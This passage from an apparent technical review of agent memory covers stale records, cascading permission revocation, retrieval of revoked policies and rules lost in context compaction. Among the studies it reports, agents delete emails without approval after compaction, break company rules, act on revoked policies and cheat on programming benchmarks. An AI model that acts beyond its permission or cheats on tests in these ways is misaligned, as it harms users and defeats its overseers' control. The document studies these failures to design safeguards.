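An agent that has retired a verdict still needs a new one. The release agent can rerun its security check, and FALLOUT provided a tool that was always right, but many notes can't be rechecked with such a tool. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list of "important contacts" that a model derived from a user's calendar. The user had defined who counts as important, such as anyone with a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks. If the user changes that definition, the list may be wrong even though no calendar entry has changed.

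MemShift measures noticing and repairing separately. For records whose correct value has changed,

```
accuracy  =  (1 − m) · r  +  m · a
```

where m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is how often it was right after deriving a value again, and a is how often it was right when it had missed the change. After a redefinition, a memory that never noticed changes was right on 7.5% of the affected values of this kind. One that noticed nearly all of them and had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model derive the values again was right on 6.7%. A test of final answers alone would rate the two about equally bad, although only one of them had trouble noticing.

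Exact calculation by ordinary code got at least 91% of these values right, while none of the four open-weight models exceeded 25%. Giving the Qwen model every relevant record didn't help (7.1%), but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% that way. Qwen did much better when it wrote a small program for each definition, which was then run on the records. When an agent can't recalculate a value reliably, it should probably leave the value as "not established" rather than store a fresh guess.

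MemShift also shows that edges pointing only to the records a conclusion used can miss changes. Xu and colleagues tested a memory that rederived a value when its definition changed or when there was activity in the threads and entries the model had cited. It missed 16.9% of changed values after edits to the records and 32.4% after a redefinition, mostly because a new record became relevant later. For example, a new meeting can make someone an important contact without altering any meeting already on the list. Likewise, a note that no known advisory affects version 4 depends on the absence of such an advisory, and an edge can't point to an advisory that doesn't exist yet. Unlike Tether's single list of parents, Doyle's out-list can record that a conclusion depends on something being absent.

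### Retiring too much

A system that follows edges can also retire records that are still good. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate the cost in a small example. An agent's plan covers a piece of programming, an audit and a joint release that needs both. Each of the first two is complete with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A wrong decision costs 1/4 for the programming or the audit and 1/2 for the release. Then the audit's receipt turns out to be invalid. The expected losses are:

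```
keep the old plan:        1/2 · 1/4 (audit)  +  1/4 · 1/2 (release)  =  1/4
reset both projects:      1/2 · 1/4 (programming done twice)         =  1/8
retire only the receipt:                                                0
```

Resetting everything is better than doing nothing, but it throws away finished work for no reason.

False dependency links between records cause the same kind of waste. As Xiong and colleagues note, two records can share a topic without one depending on the other. In StateGraph, removing the test of whether one record depends on another raised the rate of wrongly retired records from 5.2% to 19%.

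How much a spurious edge matters depends on what the agent does next. When Tether's developers added 20% spurious edges, the agent made twice as many checks on unaffected objects (0.30 per object instead of 0.15) but was no less safe. When they deleted 20% of the real edges, the agent published 21.2% of the objects that had a failure upstream. So when a reliable check is available, recording a doubtful edge is better than leaving it out. Tether already errs in this direction by withdrawing a verdict whenever something it rests on has a newer version. This rule withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, and a verdict that passes a new check can be withdrawn again the next time it is read.

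Tether's rule requires every parent to pass. That is right for software, since one bad library is enough to compromise a program, but wrong for a record with two independent supports, such as a ban on the EU server from both the owner and the legal department:

```
version 4 passes        needs   library A      AND   library B
EU server is off limits needs   owner's order  OR    legal department's ban
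```

An edge labeled only "rests on" doesn't distinguish these cases. The store has to group the edges into separate justifications, as truth maintenance systems do, or look for other support before retiring anything. Without the search for other support, StateGraph wrongly retired 21% of records.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a step in a system that repairs an agent's work after someone has identified a faulty record. The system traces everything that used the record and keeps any item that also has a source outside the affected group. Affected items don't count as sources for one another, which rules out circular support. With this step, the system kept all the sound records instead of 98.6% of them and made fewer model calls, but the agent then completed only 85.3% of tasks correctly, down from 88.0%. One likely reason is that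 a single outside source is enough to keep an item, even if it supports only part of it. For example, the system would keep a plan that sets both a destination and a budget when the source supports only the destination.

Such repairs also change only the agent's own records. If the release agent had installed version 4 before day 22, retiring the security note wouldn't remove the program from any server. The agent would also have to follow the edges to its past actions and tell the owner which servers are running the withdrawn library.

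Tether presents doubtful items as "not established", which suits verdicts and permissions because an agent that sees this label checks before it acts. But if the code presented a ban such as "stay off the EU server" as not established because the backup works again, the agent might conclude that it is free to deploy. FALLOUT contains only verdicts, so it can't show how often that would happen.

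## Permissions that were passed on and then revoked

Just as version 4's security check depended on a library, the release agent's permission to deploy without asking depends on Ana. She granted it on day 5, using authority the owner had given her, and left the company on day 25.

The agent can rerun a security check, but it can't find out whether it is allowed to deploy to the servers by testing them. A permission exists only because someone granted it, and it is valid only if that person had the authority to grant it. The holder can sometimes pass the permission on, and can also lose it because of something that happens to someone else, such as the person who granted it losing their own authority.

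The owner's order on day 26 itself permits that day's deployment. Ana's permission matters for the next one, which the agent would make without asking anyone.

### Grant graphs

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses this problem for System R, an IBM research database. A table's creator has every right to it and can grant rights to other users, with or without the "grant option", the right to pass them on. The grants form a graph in which each grant is an arrow from the grantor to the recipient. A user has a right if a path of arrows leads from the table's creator to that user and every arrow except the last carries the grant option.

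The release agent's graph is owner → Ana → agent. The second arrow is valid only if the first includes the grant option, and it might not. "Ana can authorise deployments" might mean only that she can approve them one at a time. In that case the agent never had a valid standing permission, and her departure doesn't change that. The rest of this example assumes that she could pass the permission on.

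Griffiths and Wade define revocation as leaving users with the rights they would have if nobody had ever made the revoked grant. Ana's grant to the agent would have failed without the owner's grant, so revoking the owner's grant also removes Ana's. This effect, called cascading revocation, is like a repeal in that it doesn't undo what the agent did while it held the permission.

*Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) defines the cascading form of SQL's REVOKE command in terms of chains of grants. The database lists every chain that starts from an administrator, discards those that contain the revoked grant, and keeps only the grants that appear in a remaining chain.

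A revoked right can appear to survive when grants form a circle. Suppose Ana grants her right to Ben on day 6 and Ben grants it back to her on day 8. If the owner then revokes Ana's right, each still appears to hold it through the other. System R keeps a grant only if the person who made it still holds the right from an earlier grant. Ana's only remaining grant dates from day 8, so System R revokes her day 6 grant to Ben, and then Ben's grant to her. Doyle's truth maintenance system had to handle the same kind of loop between beliefs.

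The dates also matter when there is no circle. If a second manager with authority over deployments had independently granted Ana the right on day 10, she would keep it after the owner revoked his grant. But the agent would lose the permission she gave it on day 5, because the owner was her only source on that day. In System R, an owner who wants tighter control can label a grant. Anything Ana passed on under that label would end when he revoked his grant, even if she had an older right from somebody else.

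### When the grantor changes jobs

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) objects that cascades can be very disruptive, because people's rights usually depend on their jobs. If a company promotes Ana and revokes her old rights, a cascade deletes every permission she gave and every permission that followed from those, and someone has to issue them all again.

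The alternative is to remove only the grant that the revoker names, but that leaves open what happens to the grants that depended on it. Bertino and colleagues transfer them to the revoker, so the owner becomes the grantor of the agent's permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the dependent grants stay on file but give no authority unless the person who made them regains her authority.

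| Rule | What happens to Ana's grant to the agent | May the agent still deploy? | If Ana regains her authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading removal | The system deletes it | No | She has to grant it again |
| Named grant only, dependents dormant | It stays on file without effect | No | It takes effect again |
| Named grant only, dependents transferred | The owner becomes its grantor | Yes | Nothing changes |

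Transferring the permissions to the owner suits a promotion, since the work Ana set up should continue. But it makes the owner responsible for permissions he may never have seen, and Bertino and colleagues suggest informing him or logging who first made each grant. After a departure, making the permission dormant seems better for an agent. The agent loses the permission at once but keeps the record, so it can ask the owner whether he wants to renew it. The danger is that Ana might return in two years with authority over deployments for some other reason, and the old permission would become active again without anyone having considered it.

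Bertino and colleagues also add explicit denials, which block a permission without deleting it. The owner could block the agent's permission during a two-week release freeze and lift the block afterwards. These denials don't cascade, so if the owner blocked Ana's right while she was on leave, the agent could still deploy under the permission she had given it. Ana could not revoke that permission until the owner lifted the block.

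Current software also varies in whether revoking a token ends the tokens derived from it. According to Choi and colleagues, the standard for exchanging one OAuth access token for another leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the first token also ends the second. Vault, a program that manages passwords and tokens, normally revokes the tokens that came from a revoked one, but exempts "orphan" tokens, which have no parent. An agent therefore can't assume that a working token means it still has permission.

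### Two histories with the same permissions

Suppose in one case the agent's permission came only through Ana, while in another the owner had also told the agent directly that it could deploy without asking. When Ana leaves, the authority the owner gave her ends in both cases.

| | Only through Ana | Also directly from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Grants on day 24 | owner → Ana → agent | owner → Ana → agent, owner → agent |
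| Who may deploy on day 24 | Ana and the agent | Ana and the agent |
| Grant that ends on day 25 | owner → Ana | owner → Ana |
| May the agent deploy without asking afterwards? | No | Yes |

Up to day 24, the two histories match on who may deploy and on reachability, meaning who can trace a path of grants to whom. The sentence "Ana and the agent may deploy" summarises both correctly, but an agent that kept only this sentence couldn't tell on day 26 which history it was in.

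Choi and colleagues call two histories equivalent if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. They proved that, with N parties besides the owner, a single pattern of reachability can summarize at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories, no two of them equivalent.

The proof starts with a chain of grants and adds shortcuts:

```
chain:      owner → 1 → 2 → ... → N
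shortcuts:  any forward grant that skips at least one party
number:     N(N+1)/2 forward grants − N links in the chain  =  N(N−1)/2
```

The chain already connects each party to everyone after it, so adding a shortcut never changes reachability. Each shortcut can be present or absent, which gives 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories with the same reachability pattern.

Any two of these histories differ in at least one shortcut, say from party i to party j. If everyone before j except i revokes whatever they granted to j, then j can act only in the history that has the shortcut, so the two histories require different decisions. These parties all still have the authority to revoke, because the chain up to them is intact.

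With N = 2 there is one possible shortcut, which gives two histories. This is Ana's case, where Ana is party 1, the agent is party 2 and the owner's direct grant is the shortcut. With N = 10 there are 45 possible shortcuts, which give 2⁴⁵ histories, or about 35 trillion.

An agent doesn't need an enormous memory to keep track of permissions. Recording which of the 35 trillion histories occurred takes 45 yes-or-no entries, one per shortcut. Even with no restriction on who grants what, ten parties and an owner can have at most 100 direct grants of a given right. If nobody could ever revoke a permission, a list of who is currently authorised would be enough. Once revocation is possible, a compacted memory has to keep each direct grant and who made it, and the agent should work out the current permissions from those grants when it needs them.

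A partial summary makes some errors unavoidable. If all 2⁴⁵ histories are equally likely and a summary keeps only half of the 45 bits, an agent relying on it will be wrong about a randomly chosen shortcut at least 11% of the time. The agent can lower this error rate by rereading the original records, but not by reasoning more.

A company could save memory by allowing each party only one grantor per right. The agent could then not hold both Ana's grant and the owner's direct grant, so it would have no backup when she left. The theorem also assumes that the same right covers using a permission and passing it on, and that grants have no expiry dates or conditions. The exact counts therefore don't carry over to ordinary workplaces, but a case like Ana's requires only three parties and one extra grant.

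### Testing models on such histories

Choi and colleagues built pairs of histories. In each history, an organisation authorises a manager, who authorises an agent. The agent then gets a second permission, from the organisation in one history and from the same manager in the other. Both histories have the same number of grants, so a model can't tell them apart by counting. The organisation later revokes the manager's grant, and the agent asks to act. The model should allow the action in the first history and refuse it in the second. It gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

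Four open-weight models were each tested on 16 pairs. When they received an extract of at most 256 tokens that ordinary software had made from the history, three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When they also received a trusted system's decision on the current request, each model got 15 or 16 pairs right. With fake decisions in the same format but unconnected to the real permissions, every model scored zero.

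The low scores with extracts are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the extracts can leave out the facts that matter. In a related test on GPT-5.6, both histories in each pair produced the same extract, so a model could get both right only by chance. GPT-5.6 got 0 of 32 pairs right with the extracts and 30 with the full history. The high scores with a trusted decision show only that models can follow a correct answer when given one.

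Models can fail even with the full history. In another test, four open-weight models saw every event but had to answer without first analysing the case, and none got more than 3 of 128 pairs right. That test differed from GPT-5.6's in other ways, so the lack of analysis may not fully explain the low scores.

### Keeping a ledger and using one

In practice, an agent has to keep its own ledger of who granted what to whom, without knowing what anyone will ask later. Choi and colleagues tested this separately with Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Each history had 64 events in eight batches. After each batch, the model rewrote its ledger using only the previous version and the new events. It then received one more revocation and a request to act. For comparison, the models also answered from an exact ledger. The table shows how many pairs they got right.

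| How earlier grants had ended | Qwen, own ledger | Qwen, exact ledger | Gemma, own ledger | Gemma, exact ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone revoked them directly | 24 of 32 | 32 | 28 of 32 | 28 |
| A cascade removed them | 19 of 32 | 30 | 18 of 32 | 31 |
| They expired | 14 of 32 | 32 | 15 of 32 | 29 |
| Total | 57 of 96 | 94 | 61 of 96 | 88 |

The models could keep 1,024 tokens and the longest exact ledger took 833, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the prompts, which described the exact ledger as complete and warned that the model's own ledger might have gaps. Both models did worst with expired grants. No event marks an expiry, so the model has to detect it unaided.

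To find out whether errors came from the ledgers or the answers, the researchers had a program apply four test revocations to each saved ledger and work out the correct decisions from it. Qwen's ledgers passed this check in only 34 of 96 pairs, but Qwen answered 33 of those 34 correctly, so its errors came mainly from failing to keep the ledger properly.

Gemma's ledgers passed in 58 pairs, but it answered only 40 of those pairs correctly. Most of these errors involved expiry. Gemma had often kept expired grants in its ledger with the correct end dates, which is all a reader needs, yet it answered just 15 of 30 such pairs correctly. After cascades, none of its pairs of ledgers passed, often because Gemma had kept a grant but dropped the one it depended on. When the program ignored the faulty entries, the remaining entries gave the right decisions in 31 of 32 pairs.

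Both kinds of error occur in tasks that ordinary code does reliably. A language model may be needed to recognise that "Ana's last day is Thursday" ends a grant, but once that is recorded, software can trace who passed the permission to whom and compare the dates. Software can also block unauthorised actions. In two sets of 128 runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions per set. All eight took effect in the set without a check outside the model, and none did in the set with one. The check did not improve Qwen's decisions, and it needed an accurate ledger.

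### Permissions that wear out

Many permissions end without anyone revoking them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions. They argue that whether an agent may act depends on whose authority it is using, for which task, on what target and at what time, as well as on whether it holds a valid credential. In a well-designed system, authority can't grow as people pass it on. In Choi and colleagues' ledger, for example, a grant can't outlast the one it came from. If the owner had authorised Ana until day 30, she couldn't have let the agent deploy until day 60.

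A permission ends at a definite point when its end date passes or its task is finished. Other changes only make it less likely that the grantor would still agree. Ana gave her permission on day 5, before version 4 had passed its check and before anyone knew about the faulty library. Her words don't exclude a version with a withdrawn library, but she probably wasn't agreeing to that. Such a change doesn't revoke the permission, but it is a good reason for the agent to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that users' approvals in deployed agents can remain in force after the situation that justified them has changed.

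An agent could avoid this by asking before every action, but someone who has to approve many nearly identical requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the release agent deploys to five servers every Friday, asking before each deployment means 20 requests in four weeks. The owner may approve the one that matters as automatically as the other 19, so asking more often can make the owner's consent less meaningful. Some agents also have nobody to ask. Zhang and colleagues point out that scheduled agents run without a user present and depend on saved approvals.

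| What the owner approves | Requests in four weeks | What he may not have considered |
|---|---|---|
| This deployment to this server | 20 | Little, if he reads each request |
| This Friday's release, on all five servers | 4 | A problem with one of the servers |
| Friday releases until 31 March, if the security check is current | 1, plus one whenever the check lapses | A new risk that the check doesn't cover |
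| Any deployment, until further notice | 1 | Any later change to the program, the servers or the staff |

Zhang and colleagues mention two attempts at a middle course. Conleash develops reusable consent rules so that an agent has to ask less often, and *Lingering Authority* revokes a temporary permission when the episode that justified it ends. The third row of the table combines the two ideas and is probably what the release agent should request when Ana leaves. The owner reads one message about a real change, and the permission ends even if he forgets about it.

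This works only if the conditions stay attached to the permission. If an agent's memory dropped limits, as OpenJarvis's did, the case in the third row would become the case in the fourth.

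## Which records reach the agent when it acts

When the owner revokes a permission, the agent's software can mark the record as revoked and keep it on file, but the mark has no effect unless something checks it. Before deploying, the agent searches its memory store, and the language model receives the text of the records that the search returns. If the search ignores the mark, that text can include the old permission as it stood on day 5, with no sign that it has been revoked.

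### Four ways to retire a record

A memory store can delete a retired record, overwrite it with its replacement, or keep it and mark it as invalid (soft revocation). A bitemporal store replaces the simple mark with two timelines: valid time, when the fact held in the world, and transaction time, when the record was current in the store. Tamargo and colleagues use similar timelines for legal norms.

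| Method | Audit | Undoing a mistake | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nobody can see what the agent relied on | Someone has to supply the record again | A search can't return the record, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Overwriting | Only the latest value is visible | The old value has to come from another source | A search can't return the old value, but a wrong update destroys a right one |
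| Soft revocation | The old record and its mark are visible | Remove the mark | Depends on every search respecting the mark |
| Bitemporal store | An auditor can reconstruct the store on any date | Restore the earlier version and keep the mistake on file | Depends on every search using the right dates |

Suppose someone repaired the EU server's backup on day 18, but the technician mentioned it only on day 20. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each record four dates, which would look like this:

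| Record | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup is broken | day 3 | – | day 3 | day 20 |
| Backup is broken | day 3 | day 18 | day 20 | – |
| Backup works | day 18 | – | day 20 | – |

To find out what the agent believed on day 19, an auditor looks for rows that the store had recorded but not superseded by then. Only the top row qualifies, so the agent believed that the backup was broken. The two lower rows show that the backup was working. The *Guide* says the extra engineering is worthwhile for agents that run for weeks or months, such as the release agent.

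Simpler designs lose some of this. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that gives every change the date of the message reporting it, so it would put the repair on day 20. It still keeps old values. In a simulation of work on software services whose settings changed over time, LEDGER correctly answered 69 of 93 questions about what a setting had been on an earlier date. Mem0, which overwrites a fact when it updates it, answered 27 correctly. The two systems also extract and search for facts differently, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap.

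Deletion is still the right choice for a leaked password or for personal details that a user wants removed, but it has to reach every copy. In some of the tests by Islam and colleagues, a user asked the agent to forget a fact by describing it, without identifying the messages that contained it. The deleted value still reached the model in 46 cases when the model received the full conversation history with each question, and in 18 cases with Mem0. The model repeated the value to the user in 17 of those 18. With LEDGER, the value never reached the model. LEDGER finds the facts that a request describes, erases their present and past values, and leaves an empty marker where each fact was. However, Islam and colleagues wrote both LEDGER and the test, and they connected the other memory systems in a way that let those systems delete only by message number. LEDGER's deletion also doesn't reach earlier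 backups or logs.

### A revoked policy that still ranks first

Soft revocation is the best of the simpler methods for audits and for undoing mistakes, but it leaves the old text where a search can find it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the memory systems Graphiti, Mem0, langmem, cognee and Zep keep such text away from the agent. Zep runs on the same engine as Graphiti.

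Each of the nine scenarios pairs a revoked policy that allows something harmful with a current policy that forbids it. In one, the old policy lets a single reviewer approve a deployment. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary question about the policy's subject, receives the search results, and chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine language models went through each scenario ten times.

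Two configurations returned a policy that they had correctly marked as revoked. One was Graphiti with its default settings, and the other was Mem0 with its usual filter for expired records switched off. Each returned the revoked policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and each time ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Shen and colleagues then added various defences:

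| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filtering out revoked records at the store | 0% |

The instruction to ignore superseded facts did little because the model received only the text of the two policies, without dates or marks to show which was superseded. Greater capability didn't reliably help either. The models' rates ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear relation to size or price. The check on the chosen action did better, but Shen and colleagues had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real application wouldn't have in that form.

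With its usual filter on, Mem0 hid the expired policy and no agent took an unsafe action, so the 43.1% is not a failure rate for memory systems in general. The rate also depended heavily on the scenario. It was 81.0% across the four scenarios whose prompts contained no rule against the action and 12.9% across the five whose prompts had one, although the groups differed in other ways too. The ranking may partly reflect the policies' wording, since the old ones tended to be more absolute and similarity search favours such phrasing.

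The filter needs a mark that it can read. Shen and colleagues found three ways in which systems failed to enforce a revocation:

| What goes wrong | Where it happened | What an application can do |
|---|---|---|
| The store never records the revocation | cognee, langmem and Mem0, when they had to work it out from plain text | Look for conflicts itself |
| The store records it but doesn't show it to the application | Zep | Look for conflicts itself |
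| The store shows it, but the search ignores it | Graphiti, and Mem0 with its filter off | Filter out the marked records |

The marks are missing because the systems failed to notice a change, and no filter can fix that. Shen and colleagues gave five systems plain text explaining that one policy replaced another. Graphiti marked the old policy as outdated in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, while the other three systems never marked it.

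A guard built for such cases sits between the agent and its memory. It removes records that carry a mark, then looks for pairs of facts that contradict each other on the same subject and withholds the older one. When the records had no dates, an early version kept whichever came first in the search results. Those results were ordered by how well each record matched the question, not by how new it was, and the revoked policy usually matched best. On a store without dates or marks, the guard therefore withheld the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The corrected guard keeps both records and reports the conflict.

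The corrected version still makes mistakes when it has to find conflicts in plain text. In those tests it withheld 22 of 132 current facts, and on Zep it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. If the ban on the EU server were among the withheld facts, the release agent could deploy there.

### Conclusions that outlive the revoked record

A filter also misses whatever the agent wrote while relying on the old policy. In another experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had chosen the unsafe action and saved its decision as an ordinary new record. Other agents then handled related tasks with the filter on. They took the unsafe action in 72% of cases on the next task and 83% on the third, because the saved decision didn't meet the filter's criteria for removal.

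The damage was smaller when Graphiti used its own process for taking in new text. It kept only 6% of the decisions as current records, and the rate with the filter on stayed between 7% and 13%. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions would be closer to the higher figures. If the agent recorded a dependency edge from the decision to the policy when it made the decision, software could withdraw both together.

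Having a second agent check the decision gave little protection if that agent searched the same unfiltered store. Shen and colleagues had a reviewer answer an independently worded question about what the policy required. The reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had chosen it. When every agent's search went through the filter, none of them chose the unsafe action.

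### Old text beside new text

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model ignores an old record when it knows which record is newer. It used numbered statements from MemoryAgentBench, where a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. The prompt explained this rule, so the models had the information that Shen and colleagues' agents lacked.

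For each of 74 questions, each model received four statements. In one version, these were the latest statement on the subject and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. This swap lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

In a related test on Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens reduced accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the latest statement. Returning more search results to fix missed updates may therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

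The size of the effect probably depends on which facts are tested. In one example, the older statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais did write it, so a model may fall back on what it learned in training. It would have no such knowledge to make it favour an old release day over a new one. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the two causes, and both models are small. In Murshed's test, showing the year of each statement removed the harm from older versions, so a plain date may also work better than a statement number.

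*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) avoids the problem of prior knowledge by putting both the old and new values in the prompt. A typical item states that a meeting is on Thursday, then corrects this to Monday. The comparison prompt replaced the first sentence with one about a dinner on Thursday, so that the model still saw the word. The old value still shifted the models' predictions towards it, except in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose predictions moved away from it. These shifts in probability don't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

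In six of the models, preventing the answer from drawing directly on the old sentence made no difference to the old value's influence. Removing that influence also required cutting off all the text between the old sentence and the answer, including the correction. The old value had apparently affected how the model processed the correction. Leaving a retired record out of the prompt is therefore safer than including it with a correction after it.

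### Current and eligible

Whether a record is current doesn't determine whether it should influence a particular answer. If an auditor asks whether the deployment on day 8 was authorised, the agent has to find Ana's permission even though it has since ended. The instruction to publish every Friday is still current, but it doesn't affect whether the agent may deploy to the test server on a Tuesday.

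Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, build their system, PLACE, on this distinction. When something changes, one part of PLACE updates the store and reads it back to check that it now holds the right facts. When a query arrives, another part selects the records that may influence the answer:

```
Q  =  { m ∈ R  :  E(m, q, τ) = 1 }
```

R is the set of stored records available for selection, q is the query, and τ is the interpretation of that query. The rule E compares a record with the query by subject, property, scope, time and status. The model receives only the selected records, Q. Selection can exclude a record that shouldn't count, but it can't recover one that the store has lost.

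Hu and colleagues added each part separately to Mem0, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. To measure improper influence, they compared pairs of histories that differed only in irrelevant material and counted how often the answer changed.

| Controls in use | Accuracy of the store | Answers changed by irrelevant records | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | 7% | 0% |
| Updating only | 100% | 12.5% | 42% |
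| Selection only | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Each control solved the problem it was meant for, but selection alone couldn't make up for wrong facts in the store. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of combining the controls, because a trial counted as fully successful only if no ineligible record had reached the model. When only the answers were scored, adding selection to correct updating lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.71, though it raised the score slightly with a smaller model.

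The perfect scores also depend on the trusted, structured descriptions of each change and each query that Hu and colleagues gave PLACE. In practice, a language model would have to produce these descriptions from ordinary messages, and it would miss some changes.

### Live rules that disappear

A rule that still applies can also fail to reach the agent, and compaction is a common cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30. Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved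 deletions to 13, so the missing constraint wasn't the only cause.

In a larger test, the researchers inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the conversations with several methods. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Current agents probably keep more, since some of the methods don't use a language model to summarise, and the researchers had made many of the conversations by joining separate ones. But even with 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

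More capable models keep more in their summaries, though not everything. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. About one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, since each summary builds on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, even though the summary prompt called for constraints. These omissions didn't explain the cheating, because it began before the first summary.

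Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| What the user had specified | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

Their explanation is that an agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but not what it has been forbidden to do. If the summary omits "stay off the EU server", the agent can't recover that instruction from the program's code.

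Where a rule is stored therefore affects whether agents follow it after compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then asked them to break the rules. No agent did so while the rule was in view, but after compaction they broke the rules in response to 30% of the requests. In tests on three of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, by 45 when it was in a memory entry, and not at all when it was in the system message, which the software preserved in full.

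Violations rose much more for company rules than for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's identity number. Models often follow those norms without being told. Violations rose by 33 points for a company rule that confined database commands to a single region, much like the ban on the EU server. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more rules.

### Restating the rules that still apply

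One remedy is to store constraints outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a list, and attach the list to each compacted conversation. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints, and agents then complied in 93% to 96% of cases.

Repeating a rule can help even when the model hasn't forgotten it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a lasting rule, such as a limit on the number of items in a list, and tested them several turns later. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could state the rule correctly when asked in a separate copy of the conversation. More than half of the failures came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Restating the rule at every turn, checking each answer and retrying if necessary raised Gemini's success rate at turn 12 from 54% to 78%.

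But a list of rules can go out of date like any other record. Zhu and Yuan also tested what happens when the user changes or withdraws the rule. In one example, the user first wants every answer to end with the word "END" and later with "DONE". The seven models each handled five such changes under three conditions:

| What the model received | Followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
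| The conversation and the old list | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The conversation and an updated list | 0 of 35 (0%) |

The conversation contained the user's change in all three conditions, and the models nearly always followed it except when the software presented the old rule as still active. With only five scenarios, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The models' errors are understandable, since a list of active rules looks more deliberate than a remark made earlier in the conversation.

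The list kept by Wang and colleagues can fail in this way. They define a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but their procedure adds each new constraint to the list and, like the instruction memory of Hong and colleagues, has no step for removing one. If the owner lifts the ban on the EU server, the list will keep restating the ban after every compaction, and the message that lifted it may not survive the next summary.

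The software could instead rebuild the list from the memory store before each action, including only the bans and instructions that are still current. It would put the list in a part of the prompt that compaction doesn't change. The release agent would then see the EU ban on day 26 even if its search missed it, and would stop seeing it once the owner's withdrawal was recorded. An unresolved conflict should stay on the list with a note, such as "stay off the EU server; backup reported repaired on day 20, owner not yet asked".

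## When to check a remembered rule before acting on it

If the release agent's list of rules says "owner not yet asked" beside the EU ban, the agent still has to decide when to ask. Checking every record at its source before every action would leave it little time for anything else. In *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026), an agent did tasks in a simulated world where paths closed and settings changed without notice. A version that rechecked its notes whenever it had a doubt spent 70.7% of its steps on checks, yet it succeeded less often than a version that had a strict limit on checks and chose them by expected value. Dependency edges reduce the number of checks an agent needs, but it still has to choose among the rest.

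### The expected-value rule

A check is worthwhile if

```
p · L  >  c
```

where p is the chance that the record is stale, L is the loss that the check would avoid if it is, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the technician's remark about the backup leads the release agent to estimate a 50% chance that the owner would now lift the EU ban. Asking the owner costs €50 of his time. The agent obeys the ban until he answers, so L is the cost of leaving the EU server without the new version.

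| | The release changes a button's colour | The release closes a security hole |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban is stale (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if the EU server misses the release (L) | €40 | €5,000 |
| Expected loss (p · L) | €20 | €2,500 |
| Cost of asking (c) | €50 | €50 |
| What the agent should do | Obey the ban without asking | Ask the owner |

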